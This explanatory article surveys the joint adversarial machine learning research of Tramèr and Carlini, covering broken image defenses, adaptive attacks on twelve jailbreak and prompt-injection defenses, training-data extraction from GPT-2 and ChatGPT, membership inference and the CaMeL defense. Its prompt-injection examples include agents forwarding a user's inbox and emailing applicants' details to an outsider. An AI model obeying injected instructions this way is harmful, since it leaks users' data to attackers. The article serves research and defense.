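# Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini: joint research on attacking machine learning systems

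## Who the two researchers are and what they have written together

Florian Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich. Nicholas Carlini is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and worked at Google until 2025. Both work in adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. Between March 2019 and February 2026 they published at least 44 papers together, all with other co-authors.

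Many of these papers describe attacks, which serve mainly as measurements. For example, a researcher can check a developer's claim that a model keeps its training data private by trying to extract the data.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A few well-placed stickers on a stop sign may keep a car's camera system from recognizing it, though a driver still would. Much of the field developed around this problem in image recognition, and researchers later applied its methods to language models.

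Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on language models that differ in who the attacker is. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets the model to do something its developer meant to prevent. For example, a pupil might persuade an AI homework tutor to write the whole essay. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. An assistant asked to summarize the user's inbox might then forward it to a stranger instead.

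Other attacks target the training data. *Training data extraction* uses a model to recover text or images it was trained on, for instance when a chatbot's reply contains a real person's phone number from a web page in its training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. Even this can do harm. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *Data poisoning* changes a model's behavior by planting material in its training data. For example, a restaurant owner might flood a review site with praise, knowing that a recommendation system will learn from it.

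How serious each of these attacks is depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. A bicycle lock that stops a thief with pliers may be useless against one with an angle grinder. In machine learning, an important part of the threat model is the attacker's access to the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's design and its weights, the numbers set during training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two weaker attackers. Both can send the model inputs, but one sees the scores it gives to each possible output, while the other sees only the final output.

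Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, and an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Nasr and colleagues cite him for the modern version of this principle, that anyone evaluating a defense must assume an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Otherwise a good result may only mean that the test used a weak attacker. An attack that meets this standard is called an *adaptive attack*. It is designed against one particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works.

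Nasr and colleagues set a demanding standard. They accept defenses that, like encryption, are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but not defenses that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours. They acknowledge that a filter can fail this standard and still be useful, because it stops some unsophisticated attackers.

### Two careers before 2019

Carlini came to machine learning from software security. He earned both his degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, finishing his PhD under David Wagner in 2018. His page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists a 2014 paper with Wagner on breaking defenses against return-oriented programming, a way of hijacking a program by stringing together pieces of its own code. In 2016, he and Wagner broke a defense for neural networks.

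The defense, defensive distillation, was a training method meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Attack algorithms use the slope of the model's output to work out which way to change each pixel. Distillation made the scores entering the network's last step, the softmax function, very large. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and when the scores are that large, the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and the slope is nearly zero, so the standard algorithms stalled. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores again inside the attack and made two other minor changes. The modified attack made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

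A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three new attack algorithms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In earlier tests, distillation had cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new algorithms succeeded every time, with or without distillation. The defense had left the adversarial examples in place and only kept the older algorithms from finding them. By 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye had found the same sort of fault in most of the defenses presented at one of that year's main machine learning conferences.

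Tramèr started in cryptography, the subject of the earliest papers on dblp's *Florian Tramèr* page. He studied at EPFL in Lausanne and began a PhD at Stanford in 2016 under the cryptographer Dan Boneh. That year he also published an attack on companies that sell predictions from a model they keep secret. Customers send data through a prediction interface and get back an answer, usually with a confidence score. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that a customer could use those answers to copy the model.

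For simple models the method is school algebra. Suppose the service runs a logistic regression, which gives each of the *d* features of an input *x* a weight and turns the total into a probability *p*. Then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* stands for the *d* weights and *b* is a constant. The attacker chose *x* and can read *p* off the reply, so every query yields one linear equation. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to solve for them all. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the team devised a different algorithm that traces the paths through the tree. They ran their attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon. The obvious remedy is to stop returning confidence scores. That weakens the attack, but someone who sees only the answers can still train a rough copy on them.

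Carlini and Tramèr each looked for information that a system's design revealed. Carlini examined the last layer of a network, and Tramèr examined a decimal number that a company had added for its customers' convenience.

### From 2019 to 2026

Their first joint paper was *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper from March 2019 with Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen as first author. Work on adversarial examples had concentrated on models that are too sensitive, where a tiny change to the input changes the model's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. This paper examined models that are not sensitive enough. For example, someone alters a handwritten 3 until any person would read it as an 8, but the model still answers 3.

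Fixing the first fault can cause the second. Suppose a model gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original, where ε limits how much the pixels may change. If the true digit changes somewhere within that distance, the model must be wrong there. Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this second kind of attack than classifiers with no defense. A follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), defined the two faults formally. They are cleanly separate only if no change smaller than ε alters the true label. The team also argued that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples to the training set, might help against both.

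Their joint work then widened quickly. In 2020 they released a study that broke a series of published defenses and, in December, their first paper on extracting training text from a language model. Their joint papers, counted by the year each first appeared, number one in 2019, five in 2020, four in 2021, ten in 2022, ten in 2023, seven in 2024 and six in 2025. The rise follows Tramèr's year as visiting faculty at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, in 2021 and 2022. Carlini had worked there since 2018. Andreas Terzis, who hosted the visit, co-wrote seven of the joint papers. The visit probably helped, although ten papers had appeared by the end of 2021 and the two clearly did not need to share an employer. Tramèr has been at ETH Zurich since 2022, where he leads the SPY Lab. On the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* page, he says he currently studies the worst-case behavior of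 large language models.

Carlini left Google in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the years, and that the leadership of Google DeepMind, into which Google Brain had merged, did not share his view that research on security flaws should be "open by default". He planned to spend a year at Anthropic and was still there in April 2026 (Willison, 2026). He and Tramèr continued to work together after the move. Their October 2025 paper has 14 authors, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three direct competitors.

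The most recent paper in the count, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026), uses language models to work out who is behind pseudonymous online accounts. The attackers in its threat model include a stalker looking for one victim's hidden account.

The total of 44 comes from several lists. Tramèr's CV of January 2026 lists Carlini as a co-author of 34 of 68 conference papers, 4 of 9 workshop papers and 4 of 10 manuscripts, a total of 42. dblp lists one more, a preprint from November 2024, and the deanonymization paper brings the total to 44. The October 2025 paper is still a manuscript in the CV, but *FlipJev* (2026), a study of attacks on decision models, cites it as a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. Since the CV stops in January 2026, 44 is a minimum.

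Carlini co-wrote half of Tramèr's conference papers, but that share understates how closely the two have worked, because all 34 joint papers date from 2020 or later. Of the 56 conference papers in Tramèr's CV from those years, Carlini co-wrote three in five.

| Subject | Joint papers | Years | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 19 | 2020–2026 | Training data extraction, membership inference, flawed privacy schemes, deanonymization |
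| Adversarial examples and how to test defenses | 12 | 2019–2025 | Excessive invariance, broken image defenses, tools meant to protect artists' work from AI |
| Data poisoning | 5 | 2021–2024 | Corrupting data collected from the web, planting hidden triggers |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 4 | 2023–2025 | Attacks on language-model safeguards, a design that resists prompt injection |
| Other | 4 | 2024–2025 | Copying part of a commercial language model, watermarks, rigged leaderboards, new ways to profit from hacking |

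The grouping involves some judgment. For example, a 2022 paper on poisoning a model so that it leaks more of its data could go in either of two rows. Privacy is still the largest subject by a clear margin, even if the papers on language-model safeguards are counted with the tests of defenses. The safeguards papers are few and recent, and the two researchers do not expect work in this area to be easy. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with two of Tramèr's students, argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and that the problems are also less clearly defined with language models.

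### Who did what

Eight of Tramèr and Carlini's joint papers list their authors by surname, so readers can't assume, as they usually do with machine learning papers, that the first author did most of the work and the last author supervised it. Tramèr's CV marks five of the eight as alphabetical and three as reverse-alphabetical. Carlini comes first on all five alphabetical papers, while Tramèr comes first and Carlini last on the three reversed ones.

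The October 2025 paper includes a statement of who contributed what. Carlini and Milad Nasr originally asked whether reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) could serve as an adaptive attack on language-model defenses. Three other authors had independently suggested something similar. Carlini then built and ran the gradient-based attacks, which grew out of his 2016 work. Tramèr, Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie proposed having human attackers try to break the same defenses, and Schulhoff and Ilie organized that part. Nasr ran the reinforcement learning attacks and managed the project. Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr wrote the first draft.

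The 24 joint papers from 2023 onward follow a similar pattern. Carlini is first author of six, none of which lists its authors alphabetically. Members of Tramèr's group at ETH are first or joint first authors of nine. Tramèr is first author of none, as one would expect of a professor who supervises students. Explaining in *Career Update* why he had not chosen a university, Carlini wrote that he was better at implementing something well than at advising someone else on how to do it.

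Matthew Jagielski co-wrote 20 of the 44 papers and Nasr co-wrote 15, so Tramèr and Carlini share credit for the method with them.

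## How they test whether a defense works

Tramèr and Carlini test defenses with adaptive attacks. Many developers instead run a *static evaluation*, which tests a defense only on a fixed set of known attacks. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but a defense can pass by blocking only those attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses against adversarial examples, twelve for image classifiers and one for speech recognition, and described how they found each attack, including their failed attempts.

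### The adaptive attack, step by step

The attackers start by reading the paper that proposes the defense, looking for reasons the defense might still fail. Then they read the source code, which is often a better guide to what the defense does. From this they form hypotheses, for example that only one of the defense's many parts contributes to its robustness. Next they choose a *loss*, a number that should rise as the attack gets closer to success, and an algorithm to increase it. If the attack fails, they work out why and try again.

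The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes an image in many small steps:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here *x*ᵢ is the image after *i* steps, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L* measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so each pixel moves by the same amount, the step size α, in the direction that raises the loss. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value. A common choice for ε is 8/255, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random point within this limit and may take 1,000 steps.

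How well PGD works depends on the loss it optimizes. One of the thirteen defenses tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the model's scores shifted. The standard loss rewards an attack for making the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer, and the detector flagged that abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered their image until the model gave it the same scores as an ordinary image of something else. The defense's reported detection rate was 71.4%. With one source of noise, it caught 17% of the new adversarial examples, and it caught none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

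### Thirteen defenses, thirteen breaks

The team chose thirteen defenses, each illustrating a different idea, from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. They selected the defenses before they knew the weaknesses and reported on every one. The original papers all claimed that their defenses withstood white-box attacks, and nearly all of them already included some kind of adaptive attack.

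Tramèr and colleagues got around all of the defenses, and all but one of the author teams they contacted agreed that the attacks worked. Most of the defenses added no robustness. The team needed no new techniques, so they concluded that the problem was how researchers used existing tools. For example, many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Peer review and a first adaptive attack had not been enough to catch these failures. The team picked the defenses for variety and not at random, so the result does not mean that every published defense would fail.

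Simplicity was the main theme of the team's attacks. They were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose and improve. Where possible, the team attacked the whole defense at once, including any preprocessing of the image. When a defense had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered. One defense combined three neural networks, four scoring terms and a lot of randomness. The team noticed that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model got it wrong.

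*Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. The team found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone, although many researchers claim that the combination makes their defense work even better. This can happen when the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, because the model then never learns to resist the ones a stronger attack would find.

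### A worked case: k-Winners-Take-All

*Gradient masking* occurs when a defense looks strong only because it hides the gradient, the slope that attack algorithms follow, as defensive distillation did. It can happen by accident. One of the thirteen defenses took the exponential of the model's scores and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically, but rounding errors made the gradient unstable. Removing both operations was enough to break the defense.

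A toy function, not taken from the study, shows why masking does not remove the weakness. Let *f*(*x*) be *x* rounded down to two decimal places. Its graph is a staircase of flat steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and calculating it at *x* = 0.505 does not show which direction increases *f*. However, *f*(0.505) is 0.50 and *f*(0.605) is 0.60, so the average slope between those points is 1. An algorithm can therefore find the direction of increase by comparing points that are further apart.

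The k-Winners-Take-All defense created such jumps on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. In the version the team attacked, *k* was a tenth of the layer. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the model's scores jump. Unlike in the toy example, the slope between jumps isn't exactly zero, but it doesn't show what the scores will do after the next jump.

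Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original paper. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss around some images and saw it jump after changes to the image far smaller than 0.1%. Their final attack measured the loss over a wider area around the image, estimating the average slope at each step from 20,000 randomly altered copies.

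| Model (CIFAR-10 images, ε = 8/255) | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is the more worrying one. Adversarial training offers real protection on its own, and adding k-Winners-Take-All destroyed it.

### Twelve defenses for language models

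Five years later, many researchers were testing defenses for language models on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues ran four families of adaptive attack on twelve of these defenses. Gradient-based attacks adapt the image methods to text. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores. The search attack keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the most promising ones. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

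The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Most of the original papers had reported a rate close to zero, but the new attacks raised it above 90% for most of the defenses.

| Type of defense | How it works | Defenses | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives the model extra instructions or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
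| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | All cases for Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

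The team tested each defense on the kind of benchmark its own authors had used, so the table does not rank the defenses against each other. It gives two figures for MELON, which runs an AI agent a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who knew all about it succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping it secret gave little protection.

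On a selected subset of the scenarios, the human participants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. A developer who relied on the search alone would therefore have missed the weakness in almost a third of these scenarios. The human figure combines the results of a large crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant beats the program.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests are misleading. Defenses with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is little evidence that a defense works, so the team recommends that developers also explain the defense to human testers and have them attack it. They also recommend checking the scoring, because the models that judge whether an attack succeeded can be fooled. The team checked all of its own successful attacks by hand.

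In their position paper, which appeared at ICML 2026 under the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Attacks on images have clear rules. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε and wins if the label is wrong. In a jailbreak, the attacker may type anything, and no formula determines whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often let another language model decide, and many of these automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defended model's usefulness is also hard to measure, but it matters because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

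Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, as some researchers argue, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They also respond to the view that the field has simply moved on from toy problems to real ones. They think demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if "harm" stays vague, but that scientific progress needs narrow problems with clear rules. They argue that if researchers can't solve those, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

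### Can AI do the attacking?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini and Tramèr later helped to test this claim with *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 are real research code, and the other 24 are deliberately easy to read and come from a course on breaking defenses. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and it counts as breaking a defense if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

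In the version published at ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defenses. The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models have long been superseded, and today's agents would probably do much better.

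The earlier version reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22 and successfully attacked 11. The largest group of failures therefore came before the attack had begun. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Better programming skills should fix that. Another failure is closer to the subject of the 2020 paper. When a defense masked its gradient, so that following it didn't help the attack, the agent never found a way around the problem.

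Researchers have since automated attacks on language-model agents too. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that the attacks in the twelve-defense study are hard to reproduce because people often helped to produce them. In their own test, a language model writes a prompt injection, gets feedback only on whether it worked, infers the likely type of defense and tries again. PIGuard, one of the filters in the table above, blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same filter, but on a different setup and with access to the filter's confidence scores. An automated test like *AutoDojo* can therefore expose a weak defense while understating how weak it is.

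In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed general attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, though designing such an algorithm is a different task from working out why a particular defense fails. The 2020 claim was wrong if taken literally, but a person or an AI system still has to fit the attack to the defense.

### When an attack fails

One objection to this approach is that a failed attack proves nothing, since the defense may be sound or the attackers may have missed something. Nasr and colleagues accept this. In their view, testing can never prove that a defense is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken. A failed attack is stronger evidence when the attackers have tried harder.

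A guarantee requires an argument about the design that covers every possible attack. Researchers have such proofs for small, strictly limited changes to images. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models, because nobody can formally define the attacker's goal or limit what the attacker may type. However, developers can build a system that limits the damage a fooled model can do.

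### CaMeL, a defense of their own

In March 2025, Tramèr, Carlini and eight colleagues published CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection based on that idea. CaMeL is also the best answer to a second objection, that the two researchers only break things.

CaMeL builds on a design by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. A first language model, which is given only the user's request, writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it. A second model, which cannot take any actions, reads the notes and extracts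 the name and address. An injection hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the program was finished before either model read them.

A flaw in Willison's original design still let the injection replace Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before a sensitive step such as sending an email, it checks this record against security policies. If the address doesn't come from a trusted source, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the email.

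In the original tests, CaMeL blocked all known prompt injection attacks and could still do most of its tasks, according to *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, a page by Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funded the work. In a later benchmark of systems with several cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). One of CaMeL's authors co-wrote that paper.

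CaMeL's protection requires more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times the normal input tokens and 2.73 times the normal output tokens for the median task, the highest token use of any defense in the comparison. Users also have to write the security policies and keep them up to date. Willison points out that people who must constantly approve actions may end up approving everything.

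CaMeL also works less well when the steps of a task depend on untrusted material, as when a user says "do whatever this email asks". People often leave the details of a task to an agent, and Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often on such open-ended requests.

The same problem arises with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which Tramèr co-wrote, adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for the simpler office tasks used in earlier tests of CaMeL. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also show the agent a fake cookie banner that led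 to a malicious website, and the agent would click on it because its plan included dismissing cookie banners.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when they connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL but without security policies. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database, the second summarized them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated everything it received from the second as instructions from its user. An injection hidden in the database could therefore make it email the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent was secure by itself. The team closed the gap by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, which lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0%. The drop was small, presumably because few of the benchmark's attacks used this route, but an attacker who knew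 the design would have targeted it.

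## How they measure leaks from training data and the risk of poisoned data

Tramèr and Carlini also look for the worst case when they study privacy. A model may reveal nothing about nearly everyone in its training data and still output one person's home address. That leak is what matters to that person, but it would barely change an average over the whole dataset.

### Extracting text from GPT-2

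In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019, could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Many researchers at the time assumed that large language models did not memorize individual passages, because they associated memorization with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. GPT-2 had memorized these passages even though its average prediction error was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new data.

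The team first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. It generated a third of them without a prompt. For another third, the team made the choice of first words more random than usual, which led to less common text. The rest began with a few words from ordinary web pages. Most of the output was new text, so the team then had to find the memorized passages.

A natural guide is *perplexity*, which measures how much a text surprises the model:

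perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token based on the ones before it. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does repetitive text, such as "I love you" repeated many times. The team therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with other measures. One was how much zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink the passage. Zlib shrinks repetitive text a lot but a phone number very little, so a passage with low perplexity that zlib compresses poorly may be memorized. Other comparisons used the perplexity of smaller versions of GPT-2 or GPT-2's perplexity on the same passage in lowercase.

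The team ranked three sets of passages in six ways, producing 18 lists. They took 100 highly ranked passages from each list, searched the web for all 1,800 by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the original training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. On the best list, 67 of 100 were memorized. Many of the 604 were news reports, software licenses or error logs, but 16 contained private individuals' contact details.

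Carlini and colleagues also found that larger models memorize more. One training document contained a list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra hints. The team examined only 1,800 candidates, so the true number of memorized passages is probably much higher than the 604 they found, which make up 0.1% of the text generated.

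### What chat training hides

Searching by hand limits how much anyone can check, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They merged four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus and indexed it so that a program could quickly look up any string. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in the corpus. To choose this length, they looked for accidental matches between the corpus and newer news articles. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

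The corpus was a stand-in for the secret training data of commercial models, so the method undercounts leaks. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in the corpus.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, at first seemed to leak very little training data. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to memorized passages, compared with 0.85% for a related model that followed instructions but wasn't trained for conversation. Either the chat model had memorized less or its training stopped it from reproducing what it had memorized. The team then found an unusual kind of request that made it stop responding conversationally, and they extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages for $200.

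They took the 1,000 longest passages and gave both models all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed 3.5% correctly and the related model 75%. The chat model had already produced all these passages in response to other requests, so the usual memorization test missed nearly all of them. This resembles gradient masking, in which a defense blocks the standard attack but leaves the weakness in place.

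The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the number of passages at 27,171 and adds a second attack. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, to turn the chat models back into ones that simply continue a text. Afterwards, 23.7% of GPT-3.5's responses and 20.5% of GPT-4's contained memorized text, up from 0.3% and 1.0%. OpenAI has blocked the first attack, but Nasr and colleagues expected the second to be harder to prevent without major changes to the service.

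All these models are long obsolete, and the percentages don't apply to current ones. More recent work studies longer texts and uses stricter controls. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examines whether entire books can be recovered from commercial models, a question that also comes up in copyright lawsuits.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training text proves little without a comparison to text the model can't have seen. An earlier study had extracted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure made Llama 2 13B, an older open model, produce a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended, so the procedure had evidently supplied the answer. This objection is weaker against the ChatGPT study, because its requests didn't contain the text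 that came out.

### Membership inference from first principles

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's error on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The attack was right about 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. But a low error may just mean that the image is easy, and for the 1% of images with the lowest error, which the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time.

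Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), takes into account how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them see the record in question and half don't. For each one, the attacker notes the probability *p* that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to a score:

φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

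This is the same conversion that Tramèr had used to copy models in 2016. Here it serves to make the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the scores of the models that saw the record ("in") and another to the scores of those that didn't ("out"), and then compares the height of the two curves at the target model's score:

Λ = *N*(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / *N*(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

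Here μ is the mean of each curve and σ its standard deviation.

Take an invented record for which the "in" scores have a mean of 4, the "out" scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target model's score is 5. Then

Λ = e^(−(5 − 4)²/2) / e^(−(5 − 2)²/2) = e^(−0.5) / e^(−4.5) = e⁴ ≈ 55.

The score is about 55 times more likely if the model saw the record than if it didn't. For an easy record with means of 5.5 and 5, the same score would give a ratio of about 0.9, so the attacker would learn almost nothing. The simple attack would treat both records alike.

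Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers measure an attack's success. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first exposes one user in a thousand and the second is useless.

They therefore recommend reporting the share of members an attack finds (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly names (the false-positive rate) is very low. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in the CIFAR-10 test, while the simple attack found almost none. Average accuracy hides most of this difference, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the simple attack. If an attack did as well as LiRA on a hospital's model, with 10,000 patients in the training data and 10,000 outside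 it, it would correctly name 840 patients and wrongly name 10.

According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at very low false-positive rates among those that use only a model's outputs. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The CIFAR-10 test used 256 shadow models that took about six minutes each to train, but training that many copies of a large commercial language model is infeasible.

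### Membership tests on large language models

To test whether an attack can identify a large model's training data, researchers usually collect text that was probably in the data and text that definitely wasn't, then check whether the attack can tell them apart. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that an attack can often pass this test without detecting any leak from the model. They wrote simple "blind" programs that never look at the model, and these beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets they examined.

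One dataset, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that used only the dates in the text found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published attack found 43.2%. A program that used all the words did better still.

| Dataset | False-positive rate | Members found by the best published attack | Members found without the model |
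|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from two consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last row is close to a tie and mainly shows that even a one-month gap leaves traces. These tests can't show whether language models keep their training data private. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training.

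The problem is more serious if someone wants to use such a test in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate. A newspaper suing an AI company over an article would have to show how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on that article. This would require retraining the model without it, which is far too expensive even if the company revealed its data and methods.

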